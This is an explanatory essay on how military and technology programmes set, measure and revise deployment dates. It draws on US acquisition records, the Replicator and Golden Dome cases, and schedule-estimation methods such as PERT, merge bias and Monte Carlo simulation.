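# How development programmes set and revise deployment deadlines

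## What a deployment date is and how delay is measured

A deployment date is the date on which an organisation plans to put a new capability into use, such as a missile with its first battery or a satellite network with its first users. Large technology programmes announce these dates years ahead, and other people make plans that depend on them. Armies retire old equipment, shipyards leave space in a hull, and legislatures vote money. Much of the evidence on how the dates turn out comes from US military procurement, where the Department of Defense has kept records for decades. *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) uses those records to assemble more than 200 programmes begun since 1962. Most of the terms in use come from the same system, and they are less clear-cut than they seem.

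### Need date, estimate and promised date

Suppose a navy wants a new radar for its ships. Its intelligence staff expect a rival to bring a faster missile into service in 2030, so the fleet asks for the radar by 2030. This is the *need date*, the date by which someone wants the capability, regardless of what the work requires. The engineers review the design, the tests and the production line, and judge that there is a 50% chance of finishing by 2034 and an 80% chance by 2036. This is the *estimate*, a judgement of when the work will end, which should be given as a range with probabilities. The programme office has a budget to defend, and telling the legislature 2034 would mean admitting that the radar will arrive four years after the missile, so the office commits to 2032. This is the *promised date*, the date a programme commits to when dealing with those who fund or oversee it.

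Suppose the radar enters service in 2034. That is two years after the promised date, four years after the date it was needed, and on the date the engineers gave even odds of meeting. People discussing whether the programme "slipped" therefore need to say which date they mean.

A deployment date based on a real need can be firm. Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times*, describe a US Navy radar with an "in-yard need date" of the last quarter of fiscal 2019, later changed to the first quarter of 2020. If the shipyard didn't have the radar by then, construction of the destroyers would slip, possibly at great expense. For most current programmes, though, they could not tell whether the date in the requirements documents was based on a need or on what somebody thought achievable.

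### From requirement to full capability

The US system applies its most demanding procedure only to major defense acquisition programs. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the congressional audit office, gives the threshold as more than $1 billion for research, development and testing or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars.

The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) sets out the procedure. It starts with a requirement, a document that describes what the forces lack. At the materiel development decision, officials approve the search for new equipment, and analysts begin comparing ways to fill the gap. Milestone A starts a phase for maturing the risky technologies, normally with several firms competing. Milestone B authorises full development (detailed design, building and testing) and commits the money for the contracts. Milestone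 C starts production, initially at a low rate. The programme reaches *initial operational capability*, or IOC, when a first unit can use the new system in the field, by the programme's own definition. It reaches full operational capability when all the units due to receive the system have it and can use it. For the invented radar, the materiel development decision is in 2022, Milestone A in 2024, Milestone B in 2026 and Milestone C in 2030, with IOC promised for 2032.

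The programme formally begins only at Milestone B, when a single official, the milestone decision authority, approves its *baseline*. The programme manager drafts the baseline, which sets the schedule, cost and performance against which overseers will measure the programme from then on. For large programmes that reached Milestone A after October 2016, the decision authority is by default the acquisition chief of the service concerned, though the Pentagon can designate someone else. The Department of Defense instruction describes the baseline as a "binding agreement", but the parties can agree to change it. They are the decision authority, the service's acquisition executive where there is one, the programme executive officer and the programme manager, all inside the department. Neither Congress nor the contractor is a party. Replacing the approved baseline with a new one is called *rebaselining*,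 and afterwards many reports count delay from the new date.

Before the baseline is set, the decision authority approves a less binding date, the fielding target, soon after the comparison of alternatives. If the estimated IOC later falls beyond that target, the authority has to reassess the programme and may, "if justified", postpone the target.

A programme can miss its IOC date even when no single task after Milestone B runs badly late. The radar's IOC needs a working set, a ship ready to carry it and a trained crew. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being ready by the planned month, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. This is *merge bias*, the lateness that arises because a step with several inputs must wait for the slowest of them. Planners can guard against it with *margin*, time held in the schedule for problems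 not yet known. They can also try to save time through *concurrency*, starting production or deployment before development and testing have finished. The standard sequence already includes some concurrency, since low-rate production starts at Milestone C, before initial operational testing. For ships and spacecraft, where programmes avoid paying for a prototype used only in tests, the instruction allows more concurrency by letting the department merge Milestones B and C, test the first article and then put it into service.

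Parts of this process are changing. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 gives new portfolio acquisition executives the authority to direct programme outcomes, move money and adjust system features. According to AFACPO, which maintains a model of the process for the acquisition workforce, a new Joint Force Requirements Process has replaced the requirements system described in the older studies. But nearly all the programmes in the historical record ran under some version of the older sequence, and GAO still measures programmes from their start to IOC.

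### Duration and delay

*Cycle time* is the time from the formal start of a programme to its IOC. *Schedule growth* compares that duration with the one the programme expected at the outset:

schedule growth = (actual cycle time − estimated cycle time) ÷ estimated cycle time

The radar's baseline allowed six years from Milestone B, 2026 to 2032. It took eight. Growth is (8 − 6) ÷ 6, or 33 per cent. (The "estimated" in the formula is the figure in the baseline, so in practice it is the promise. The engineers' own estimate may never appear in the record.)

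According to Dwyer, cycle time represents how fast the department fields new systems, and cycle time growth represents how accurately it predicts that speed. A programme's speed therefore doesn't show whether it is on schedule. GAO reported in July 2026 that the expected cycle time of the largest programmes now averages just over 12 years. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) presents that duration as a delay, but a programme that planned for 12 years and took 12 is on schedule.

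*Schedule optimism* can be calculated on the day a programme starts, before there is any growth to measure. Tate (2016), in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, subtracts the programme's own estimate from the average cycle time of similar systems, then divides the result by that average. A programme that forecasts six years when similar programmes average eight has an optimism of (8 − 6) ÷ 8, or 25 per cent. Tate found that growth tends to exceed optimism, and suspected either a deeper problem behind the optimism or a cascade of consequences from it. Part of the gap arises because the two formulas have different denominators. If systems similar to the radar also average eight years, the radar took the average time, yet its optimism was 25 per cent and its growth 33 per cent, because optimism divides the two-year difference by eight and growth divides it by six.

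For a programme still under way, the useful figure is the *slip rate*, the number of months the expected completion date moves later for each month that passes. At a slip rate of 1, the programme gets no closer to finishing. If the office forecast in 2028 that the programme would finish in 2032, and in 2030 that it would finish in 2033, the date moved 12 months in 24, so the slip rate was 0.5.

### Where the clock starts

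Van Atta and colleagues looked for an official definition of cycle time and could not find one. They preferred to start at the materiel development decision, since the common understanding of the term is the time from concept to fielding. The department's own performance reports of 2013 and 2014 had used the length of development contracts, which gives a much shorter figure. The choice matters a great deal, as the radar shows:

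| Clock starts at | Planned years to IOC | Actual years | Schedule growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiel development decision (2022) | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| Milestone A (2024) | 8 | 10 | 25% |
| Milestone B (2026) | 6 | 8 | 33% |
| Milestone C (2030) | 2 | 4 | 100% |

Every row describes the same radar and the same two-year slip. The programme looks slow but fairly predictable when measured from an early start date, and quick but badly planned when measured from a late one.

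The first two rows also assume that someone had written down the 2032 date by 2022, but programmes often record no date that early. Van Atta and colleagues cite a departmental analysis in which roughly two-thirds of programmes had no IOC target in their initial requirements document. None of the standard programme reports they checked contained a milestone earlier than Milestone B. Researchers who measure from Milestone B are therefore choosing a starting point partly determined by the available records.

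Even then, the studies start counting at different points. Tate counts from programme initiation, which is at or just before Milestone B for most programmes but at Milestone A or earlier for some. Dwyer counts from Milestone B or C, whichever came first. Programmes that begin at C are often upgrades or variants of an existing system, so they have less left to do. For programmes that began on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route meant to finish within five years, GAO counts from the start of that earlier effort. Averages from different studies can be compared only after checking where each study starts counting.

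### Who decides that a system is operational

The end point is, if anything, less precisely defined. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the operational authority declares initial operational capability (IOC) when "the defined operational organization" has its equipment and training and can conduct missions. Each programme sets its own definition, which may require two aircraft or a squadron, with or without spare parts.

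Suppose the radar's baseline defined IOC as six ships with trained crews, but only two are ready by 2032. If the navy amends the definition to two ships, it can declare IOC on the promised date, and the recorded schedule growth will be zero. The fleet still waits until 2034 for the six ships it planned around. The change isn't dishonest and may even be reasonable, since two ships with the radar are better than none, but the schedule growth figure no longer measures what it did in 2026. Judging such a claim requires comparing the definition in the original baseline with the one in force at the declaration.

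The date a programme declares IOC can differ from the date it has a usable capability. The KC-46A tanker programme declared IOC in October 2024, but in July 2026 GAO noted that it had still not reached "required assets available", the milestone for having the necessary equipment in hand. A Navy hypersonic missile programme completed its effort on the middle tier pathway earlier than planned, but without delivering a capability. Units also sometimes receive their first systems before IOC is declared.

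An official IOC date can also understate delays in the work it depends on. The Columbia-class submarine's IOC date shows a delay of six months, but the programme estimates that the lead boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. In its 2026 assessment, GAO found only two programmes that had officially delayed IOC by more than a year since the previous assessment. Eight others had delayed tests, reviews or production decisions that must come before IOC, so I would not treat their unchanged IOC dates as evidence that they are on schedule.

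### Programmes that never finish

To estimate how long a new system will take, a planner looks for a *reference class*, a set of finished projects similar enough to the new one to serve as a guide. Cancelled programmes are missing from this set. They have no IOC date, and therefore no cycle time or final schedule growth to include in the averages.

Suppose four similar programmes start together. Three finish, after 6, 7 and 8 years, and the fourth would have needed 15 but loses its funding in year 13. The finished programmes average 7 years, but the average for all four would have been 9 if the fourth had been completed. As Tate argues, programmes that are cancelled tend to be ones that would have taken longer than average, so a record of only the finished programmes shows shorter development times than a full record would.

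How much this matters depends on why officials cancelled the programme. If they expected it to be obsolete by the time it was deployed, Tate would add its expected duration back into the figures, because its slowness led to the cancellation. If the technology did not work or there was not enough money, the case is little evidence of how long a feasible programme takes. In practice the reasons overlap. Among major programmes cancelled since 2000, Tate found few if any that were cancelled for obsolescence alone.

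GAO's 2026 assessment describes three programmes that reported being terminated or facing termination: the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years in development, the Navy's Constellation frigate after more than five, and OCX, the ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13. GAO attributes all three outcomes to schedules that development problems had extended too far. The 12-year average also leaves out six programmes that have not yet set a new IOC date, most of them because long delays have forced them to draw up new baselines.

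Statisticians can partly correct for this by entering OCX as "at least 13 years" instead of leaving it out. The usual methods assume that cancellation is unrelated to running late, but here it plainly is related, so the corrected figure will probably still be too low. Unfinished programmes need similar care because their growth so far is not their final growth. Dwyer includes active programmes only once they are five years past their start.

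Another measure is how long the forces wait for a capability, across however many programmes it takes. The US Marine Corps began trying to acquire a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier in 1995. It went through successive programmes, and when Tate wrote in 2016, it did not expect to field one before 2025. That would be a wait of at least 30 years, and each programme's cycle time would cover only part of it.

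## Finding out where the first date came from

A need date, an estimate and a promise all look the same on paper because each is written as a month and a year. To find out which one a given date is, an investigator can work backwards from the programme's current baseline to the earliest document that contains it. The investigator can then check who approved that document, how much of the design existed at the time, and whether anything outside the programme happens around the date, such as a ship's launch, the end of a budget or an election. A date that appeared before there was a design can't have come from estimating the work, and at best came from comparing the project with older ones.

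Under the American rules of the 2010s, the origin of a programme's IOC date should have been easy to trace. The date came from a requirements paper called the capability development document, which had to specify one, and earlier papers were supposed to cover when the forces would need the system. In 2015, Van Atta and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, tried to trace these dates and often could not find where they had come from.

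### What the files contained

The Pentagon's acquisition office had asked how programmes set their schedules. The IDA team read the rules and the programme documents, interviewed the officials who set requirements and those who buy equipment, and chose six programmes to examine closely. The Army's two were a laser device that protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles and a ground-based defence for fixed sites. The Navy's were a ship radar and an airborne jammer, and the Air Force's were a mobile long-range radar and an upgrade to the F-22 fighter. The team asked each programme office when it had first specified its dates, in what document and on whose authority, and what performance or money it had given up to meet them.

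The team found little information about where the first dates came from. The archive of requirements papers is on a classified network, and the team found it hard to use and apparently incomplete. They never obtained several of the papers in which the six programmes originated. They found a clear statement of when the threat would be operational only for the ship radar. The IOC dates came from papers drafted between Milestones A and B, when work on the technology was already under way. This helps explain why the team couldn't tell whether the dates reflected needs or judgements of what was achievable.

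The team also asked the offices for any sign that a programme had accepted a less capable system in order to have it sooner. The offices offered none, but the researchers found a reference to a study of that trade-off in a 2009 strategy paper for the Air Force radar. They say there may have been others that nobody remembered. They summarise that "schedules are more of an output than an input", meaning that programmes mostly decided what they wanted and what they could afford, and the date resulted from those decisions.

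The study covered only six programmes. The sponsor had asked for recent ones, so they were mostly electronics, with no new ships or aircraft, and all were years from IOC. The study therefore can't show whether well-documented dates hold better than undocumented ones. But researchers working for the Pentagon couldn't find the reasons for most of these dates, so an outsider shouldn't assume that a good reason exists in a classified file.

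### A radar, a jammer and a laser

The Air and Missile Defense Radar, the destroyer radar with the "in-yard need date", had the best-documented date of the six. Each radar needed several thousand modules made with gallium nitride, a semiconductor that delivers more power within the same space and weight but wasn't ready when the programme began. The date stayed plausible because the Pentagon's research agency and the services were paying electronics firms to develop the material at the same time.

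Even this date needs careful reading, because the IOC date in the programme's papers was the last quarter of fiscal 2023, almost four years after the radar was due at the yard.

The Next Generation Jammer depended on the same material but had no shipyard waiting for it. Officials said that they would have liked to have it in late 2009, when the Navy first fielded the aircraft that carries it. In 2015 they expected the first delivery in about 2020. Navy staff at first blamed low priority. When the researchers looked further, they found that gallium nitride had also held the jammer back, and might not have been available for 2009 at any priority. An older material might have been acceptable, with weaker performance. So the first explanation that participants give for a date may be true and still leave out the main constraint. (The team counts both the radar and the jammer as apparent "best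 practices", because both programmes dealt with the immature technology early. Eleven years' wait doesn't disqualify a programme on that view.)

The Common Infrared Countermeasures programme had the most urgent need. Heat-seeking missiles had already brought down helicopters in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Army's existing laser system weighed 325 pounds, so the Army had bought it only for the large CH-47. The new system could weigh no more than 120 pounds. In 2009 the Army planned to skip the early phases and go straight to Milestone B with off-the-shelf equipment, but it tested what the firms were offering and found none of it ready for full development. The Army started again with an ordinary programme, which reached Milestone A in 2011 and Milestone B in July 2014, five years after the original plan. The researchers ask whether the Army could have had the system sooner by funding lighter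 technology from 2003, when the weight problem emerged.

### What sets a date

According to Tate, a programme's first schedule is fairly often a constraint from outside rather than an estimate. The Ground Combat Vehicle, an Army project that never quite started, had a delivery date for its first production vehicle before anyone had identified a design concept. Tate suspects the reason was impatience. The dates for several parts of the Joint Tactical Radio System came from the expected demands of the platforms that would carry the radios, and the date for the Global Hawk Block 30 drone came from the plan to retire the U-2 spy plane.

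Tate contrasts this with the treatment of costs. The Pentagon independently estimates the cost of every major programme, and officials take that estimate seriously when they decide whether to proceed. The Pentagon's concerns about schedules don't get comparable attention, so an invented date can pass a review that would have caught an invented cost.

How far to trust an outside date depends on where it came from. *An expected threat* is a good reason to want a system but a poor guide to when it will arrive. In most of the six IDA programmes, the capability was due some ten years or more after the threat had emerged. A programme may also be redirected at a different threat, which its new IOC date alone won't show. The Army's ground-based defence was first meant to stop rockets, artillery and mortars, against which the Army already had a weaker system in Iraq. The available technology couldn't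 meet the requirement, and in September 2012 the Army redirected the programme towards cruise missiles and drones, which looked easier and suited a change in strategy. The version aimed at the original threat wasn't due to start until 2019.

*A rival's progress* is a vaguer source, since it creates urgency but rarely points to a particular month. It prompted the rush to build the atomic bomb and the dates set for Apollo and the Polaris missile. It was also the main motive for Replicator, a Pentagon drone project, though the number of months promised had a different source.

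*The retirement of an old system* sets a firm date only if the old system has to go. The Air Force's long-range radar was meant to replace one from the early 1970s that the service considered obsolete. The new radar's IOC slipped from 2014 to 2020 after the Marine Corps pulled out of the joint programme and the Pentagon cut funds and questioned the buying strategy. The old radar was expensive to support and couldn't cope with the newest aircraft or small drones, but it still worked, so the programme office could miss its date without leaving the service with no radar.

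*The budget cycle* determines when money arrives and when it runs out, so a date based on it can change with the next budget. A programme that does not spend its money on time can lose it. The jammer lost funding because a protest over its contract delayed its spending. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Defence capabilities* (2020) describes upgrades that the Ministry of Defence put off to pay for other priorities.

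*The need to keep a manufacturer in work* usually determines when a programme starts. In 1993 the Pentagon kept a third Seawolf submarine in its plans largely to give the Electric Boat shipyard something to build until the next class was ready. The yard's workload makes such a start date fairly credible, but it is little help in predicting when the boat will enter service.

*An electoral term* is the firmest deadline for the politician making the promise, but it is unrelated to how long the work will take. Two recent American programmes show what can happen to a date set this way.

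### Replicator: thousands of drones by August 2025

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would field autonomous systems cheap enough to lose. DefenseScoop quotes the goal as "multiple thousands, in multiple domains, within the next 18 to 24 months".

Hicks later described how she chose those terms in *Move Fast and Scale*, written with Sherman, her former speechwriter. Both have an interest in the project's reputation, but they are unusually open about where the timing came from. Planning, budgeting and appropriating money normally takes two years, and they wanted results within that time. The five-year plan starting in fiscal 2025 was the Biden administration's last major chance to move money towards autonomous systems, and Congress would want to see progress before that fiscal year opened in October 2024. The charter of the committee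 in charge set 18-month sprints for whichever military problem it took on, and didn't mention drones.

A small group checked whether programmes already in the funded or proposed budgets could deliver enough in 24 months, and concluded that the goal was ambitious but realistic. Tate found no such check for the Ground Combat Vehicle. The group started with the time available and fitted the quantity to it, and its analysis helped produce the phrase "multiple thousands". But Hicks announced the goal before anyone had selected the systems, and her team guarded against leaks so that opponents in the department couldn't weaken the plan. The secrecy protected the goal, but it also meant that the manufacturers had no chance to say whether they could meet it.

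The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes the analyst Bill Greenwalt, who told a House committee in October 2023 that the acquisition system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines", except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budgeting rules. Hicks disagreed. In a statement on the Pentagon's website, she said that the project was on track and gave the deadline as the end of August 2025, the latest date in the original range of February to August.

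The Congressional Research Service cited a former defence official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by the deadline. Officials who spoke to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gave a similar number but added that thousands more were on contract, which the site called major progress. Hicks had promised "multiple thousands", which means at least 2,000, so anything in the hundreds is less than half of what she promised. The drones on contract don't count, because she had promised to *field* them. Neither figure is an official count, and the Pentagon has kept most details secret, so the exact shortfall can't be calculated. But I think Replicator missed its date, since both accounts put the number fielded in the hundreds.

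The work continued under other names. The Pentagon had added a second phase in September 2024 to defend against small drones, and in August 2025 it moved that phase into a new task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, now aims to deploy more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Edwards (2026), in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*, reported in June that the department had bought 30,000 in the first phase, accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the services. Anyone checking that target in 2027 will have to decide whether a drone counts as deployed when the department buys, accepts or ships it.

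### Golden Dome: operational before January 2029

President Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States on 27 January 2025, and that May he promised to have it operational before his term ends in January 2029. His order covered every kind of missile attack, including attacks by China and Russia, and in May the Pentagon spoke of "aerial attacks from any foe". The deadline is tied to the end of his term, and nothing about the engineering points to that date.

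Official reports since then have been optimistic about the schedule. Officials claimed in April that the programme was ahead of schedule and within budget, according to Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*. A month earlier its director, General Michael Guetlein, had announced a $10 billion increase in the cost estimate, to $185 billion. He also assured lawmakers that there were "pathways to pivot" if delays arose, according to Seck (2026), in *Golden Dome has ‘pathways to pivot’ if delays arise, general says*. By August he was more concerned about money, according to Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*.

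On 14 September Guetlein gave a more precise date. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* quotes him as confident of delivering "an operational capability in the summer of '28". It also reports that a first site is already operational and that the command system has been tested successfully twice. Three days later, in remarks first reported in Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*, he said this first stage is meant to deter a strike aimed at killing the country's leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state. The full version is due by 2035. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, it will add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons and new sensors.

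The programme hasn't published the design for 2028. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests it could be largely the existing interceptors in Alaska, with some Patriot and THAAD missile batteries and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear command. The outlet inferred this, with support from one unnamed source, but it fits Guetlein's statement to senators in April that the fastest route was to upgrade and connect systems the military already runs.

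Whether Golden Dome is late depends on which stage counts. Trump promised the system within four years of his January 2025 order. Under the current plan, the first stage will take about three and a half years, so by that measure the programme will be early, and the announced date has moved slightly earlier. But most of the promised system has moved to 2035. The full version will take at least ten years, which makes schedule growth at least (10 − 4) ÷ 4, or 150 per cent.

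The cost figures show a similar gap. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully meets Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein's figure is $185 billion through 2035. He replied that the higher figure didn't reflect "what we're building". Taken at face value, his reply means the programme isn't building what the budget office understood the order to require.

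Delivering in stages may well be sensible, since a limited defence in 2028 is more useful than a complete one that exists only as a plan. The 2035 date is much less well supported. Congress had provided roughly $22.9 billion by April 2026, about an eighth of the estimate, and two presidential elections will take place before the full version is due. Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs the subcommittee responsible, has complained that last year's money came through a one-off budget bill and says the programme needs regular appropriations.

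### Questions to ask of an announced date

Some of these questions are adapted from the list that Van Atta and colleagues sent to programme offices. An outsider can often answer several of them from public documents.

1. Where does the date first appear, who approved it, and what design existed then?
2. What else happens at about that time? If a budget or a term of office ends then, treat the date as a constraint until someone produces an estimate that agrees with it.
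3. Who checked that the work fits into the time, and could they have said no? Ask whether the manufacturers took part.
4. Which parts rely on technology that doesn't work yet, and who is already paying to mature it?
5. What happens if the date passes? A half-built ship waiting for its radar gives people a strong reason to protect the date. An old system that can run for another five years gives them much less.
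6. What will the programme give up to keep the date: performance, quantity or money? If nobody has an answer, the likeliest thing to give is the date.
7. Has anyone provided the money for the whole period, or only for the first year or two?
8. What exactly counts as delivery? Write down the verb, the number and the user on the day of the announcement, because all of them can change. Ask for the exceptions as well. Looking at eight British programmes, the National Audit Office found that the ministry could declare a milestone without meeting its criteria, most often on the grounds that progress was "good enough". Each exception was supposed to come with a dated plan for putting it right, and most of the programmes had no such plan.

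## Estimating the date from the work to be done

Even when a budget or a term of office sets the date, someone still has to work out how long the job will take. The usual method is to divide the job into tasks, estimate how long each will take, and combine the estimates, allowing for tasks that run at the same time.

### The network and the critical path

Suppose the navy's new radar needs a signal processor. Engineers will take 7 months to design it. Programmers can then write the software in 10 months while a factory builds the hardware in 9. Testing needs both and takes 5 months. Planners draw this as an *activity network*, with arrows showing which tasks have to wait for which. Two paths run through it:

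- design, software, testing: 7 + 10 + 5 = 22 months
- design, hardware, testing: 7 + 9 + 5 = 21 months

The longest path, called the *critical path*, sets the earliest finish, here 22 months. A week's delay anywhere along it delays the whole project by a week. The hardware has a month of *slack*, meaning it can run a month late without delaying the finish.

Knowing which path is longest helps a manager decide where to spend extra money. Paying the factory to work faster would not bring the deployment date forward. Cutting three months from the software would bring it forward by only one month, because the hardware path would then be the longest.

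So far each duration is a single number. The critical path method, still a very common way of scheduling, generally uses only these single numbers, as Smith (2008) explains in *Superpath*. In development work the durations are guesses, so the date needs to reflect how uncertain they are.

### Three guesses for each task

PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, was an attempt to estimate a programme's completion date from the work to be done. The US Navy's Special Projects Office, which ran the programme for Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile, began work on PERT in January 1958 with the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the missile's builder, Lockheed. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) introduced it to other researchers.

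PERT asks for three durations per task. The optimistic one, *a*, is a time the team has practically no hope of beating. The most likely one is *m*. The pessimistic one, *b*, is a time that perhaps one in a hundred similar tasks would need. From these it calculates:

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

variance = ((b − a) ÷ 6)²

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance. For the critical path of the signal processor, in months:

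| Task | a | m | b | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| Software | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Testing | 3 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Whole path | | 19 | | 22 | 2.9 | 8.56 |

The most likely durations add up to 19 months, but the means add up to 22 because each task could run late by more than it could finish early. The task variances add up to 8.56, and the standard deviation for the whole path is the square root of that sum, about 2.9 months, rather than the sum of the tasks' standard deviations.

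If the total follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), these two numbers give the chance of meeting any date. Nineteen months is about one standard deviation below the mean, so the chance of finishing by then is about 15%. The date with an 80% chance of being met is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, at 22 + 0.84 × 2.9, or about 24.5 months. A manager who adds up the engineers' most likely figures and promises 19 months will therefore probably be late, even if every engineer estimated the work well.

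The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) explains where the formulas came from. The division by six in the variance comes from a rule of thumb that the standard deviation of a single-peaked distribution is roughly a sixth of its range. For the mean, the team assumed a beta distribution, a curve with fixed ends whose peak can sit anywhere between them. Calculating its mean exactly meant solving a cubic equation, so they used a straight-line approximation that puts the mean a third of the way from the most likely figure to the midpoint of the range. For the design task, the midpoint of 4 and 14 is 9, and a third of the way from 6 to 9 is 7. The team admitted choosing the curve by intuition, because "empirical evidence is lacking", and planned to leave the weights adjustable in the computer program.

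The office wanted estimates from the people who would do the work, and it warned against copying durations from contracts and existing schedules, which were often written in haste. Its *PERT Instruction Manual and Systems and Procedures for the Program Evaluation System* advised against drawing a time scale on the chart, because an engineer who could see how much time the plan allowed might choose an estimate to fit the promised date.

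The 1958 report also has an example of a schedule that failed the test. The final event in its illustrative network was due in week 82, but the calculation put it at week 92 on average, with a 5% chance of meeting the due date. The suggested remedy was a new date with a 25% to 50% chance of being met, and the example used week 90. A date set using PERT could therefore still be one the programme was more likely to miss than meet, depending on how much confidence the managers required.

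### When tasks run late together

The 15% and the 24.5 months depend on two assumptions. The first is that the total duration is roughly normally distributed. This is reasonable for a long chain of tasks, because the sum of many independent durations tends towards a bell curve whatever the distribution of each, but three tasks is rather few. The second is that the tasks are independent, so a late design makes the software no more or less likely to be late.

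Task durations are often not independent. If the same short-staffed team designs the processor and writes its software, both will probably run late. In the extreme case, where all three tasks always run early or late together, their standard deviations add up to 5 months. The mean stays at 22 months, but the 80% date moves from 24.5 months to about 26.2. The chance of finishing within 19 months also rises, from 15% to about 27%, because the tasks now run early together too. Correlation between tasks therefore matters most to someone choosing a cautious date, because leaving it out of the calculation makes that date too early.

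### Merge bias

PERT's probabilities can also be too optimistic because they are based only on the path with the longest average duration. Suppose the hardware is included again, and the factory's three guesses are 5, 8 and 17 months, which give a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. If the hardware and software durations are independent and roughly normal, there is about a 36% chance that the hardware will finish after the software. Testing has to wait for whichever is later. Although no task has become slower, allowing for this effect, called merge bias, moves the average finish from 22 months to about 22.7 and the 80% date to about 25. It also cuts the chance of finishing within 19 months from 15% to about 9%.

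The chance that all inputs arrive on time falls quickly as their number grows. With the three inputs to the radar's IOC, each 80% likely to be on time, the chance was 51%. With ten such inputs, it would be 11%. To give an 80% chance together, ten inputs would each need to be about 98% likely to be on time. A manager should therefore expect a delay even when each of ten suppliers honestly says it will probably be on time.

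GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a Coast Guard cutter whose shipbuilder was most worried about a milestone that had 57 tasks leading into it and was already five days behind. Even if each task had independently had a 98% chance of being on time, the chance of all 57 being on time would have been about 32%. Nobody did a schedule risk analysis because the contract didn't require one.

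Correlation helps where inputs merge, although it hurts along a chain. If three inputs each have an 80% chance of being on time and always run early or late together, the chance that all three are on time is 80%, compared with 51% if they were independent. An analyst who assumes independence can therefore be too optimistic about the chains in a network and too pessimistic about the merges, and these errors may not cancel out.

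PERT's designers knew about merge bias. In the 1958 report, the Navy Special Projects Office considered two parallel tasks, each averaging 12 months with a standard deviation of one month. The later one finishes after about 12.5 months on average, but PERT gives 12. As "a very rough guess", the team feared that the method made dates a couple of months too early. It kept the simplification because correlated paths were too hard to compute on the machines it wanted to use. Statisticians later studied the problem in *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis*, which notes that PERT's approximations can also identify the wrong path as critical.

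### Simulating the schedule

Modern computers remove the need for the shortcut. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the program picks a random duration for each task from its range, starts each task once all the tasks it depends on have finished, and records the finish date of the whole network. It repeats this thousands of times. If 8,000 of 10,000 runs finish by month 25, month 25 is the 80% date.

A simulation can also include particular risks, each with a probability and an effect, which is a convenient way to handle correlation between tasks. If there is a 30% chance that a supplier will fail, the analyst enters the risk once and attaches it to every task that depends on the supplier. All those tasks are then late together in 30% of the runs.

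GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* includes a case with a known outcome, a medical centre that the Department of Veterans Affairs was building in Las Vegas. The building had to be finished by 29 August 2011. GAO interviewed 14 experts, modelled 20 risks and assigned the main ones to 3,193 of the schedule's 6,098 activities. The simulation gave less than a 1% chance of finishing by 20 October 2011, a 50% chance by 1 March 2012 and an 80% chance by 17 May 2012.

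The department accepted the building on 14 December 2011. The simulation had correctly shown that the deadline was unrealistic, but the building was ready about two and a half months before the 50% date, and the model had put the chance of finishing by then at only 5 to 10%. Either the model was too pessimistic, or this was one of the lucky cases that occur now and then even with a good model. GAO also points out that such results show what is likely if the team does nothing more about its risks, and a team that has just seen a list of them may well act. One building isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it suggests treating a simulated 80% date as a fallible judgement about risks, even when it comes from thousands of runs.

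### Work and failures missing from the network

The Las Vegas schedule had no activity for commissioning the building's systems as a whole, so GAO had to add one. A simulation of the original schedule would have included no time for that work, however many times it was run. Through interviews, GAO also found 11 risks in addition to the 22 that the project executive had identified. The Coast Guard cutter programme's review listed only one risk, although 3,920 activities remained.

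Omissions like these nearly always make the date too early, because planners forget necessary tasks far more often than they list unnecessary ones. A long task list can still have gaps, since it may be long only because people have described the familiar parts of the job in great detail.

Dates are harder to estimate for technology that doesn't work yet. The Navy's instructions for the pessimistic guess told engineers to leave out "acts of God", which included wrecks, unusual strikes and the failure of a research project that all the experts had expected to succeed. Engineers had to allow for failure only where experts disagreed. This rule makes the guesses easier to give, but it excludes the kind of surprise that delays development most. The Army's helicopter laser, for example, was delayed by five years when the off-the-shelf equipment turned out not to be ready.

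Suppose the signal processor has a 20% chance of failing its tests. If it fails, the team must rewrite the software and test again, which takes another 15 months on average. Ignoring the hardware, this possibility lowers the chance of finishing within 24.5 months from 80% to 64% and moves the 80% date to about 29.5 months. The average finish moves by only 3 months, so a manager who looks only at averages will miss much of the change.

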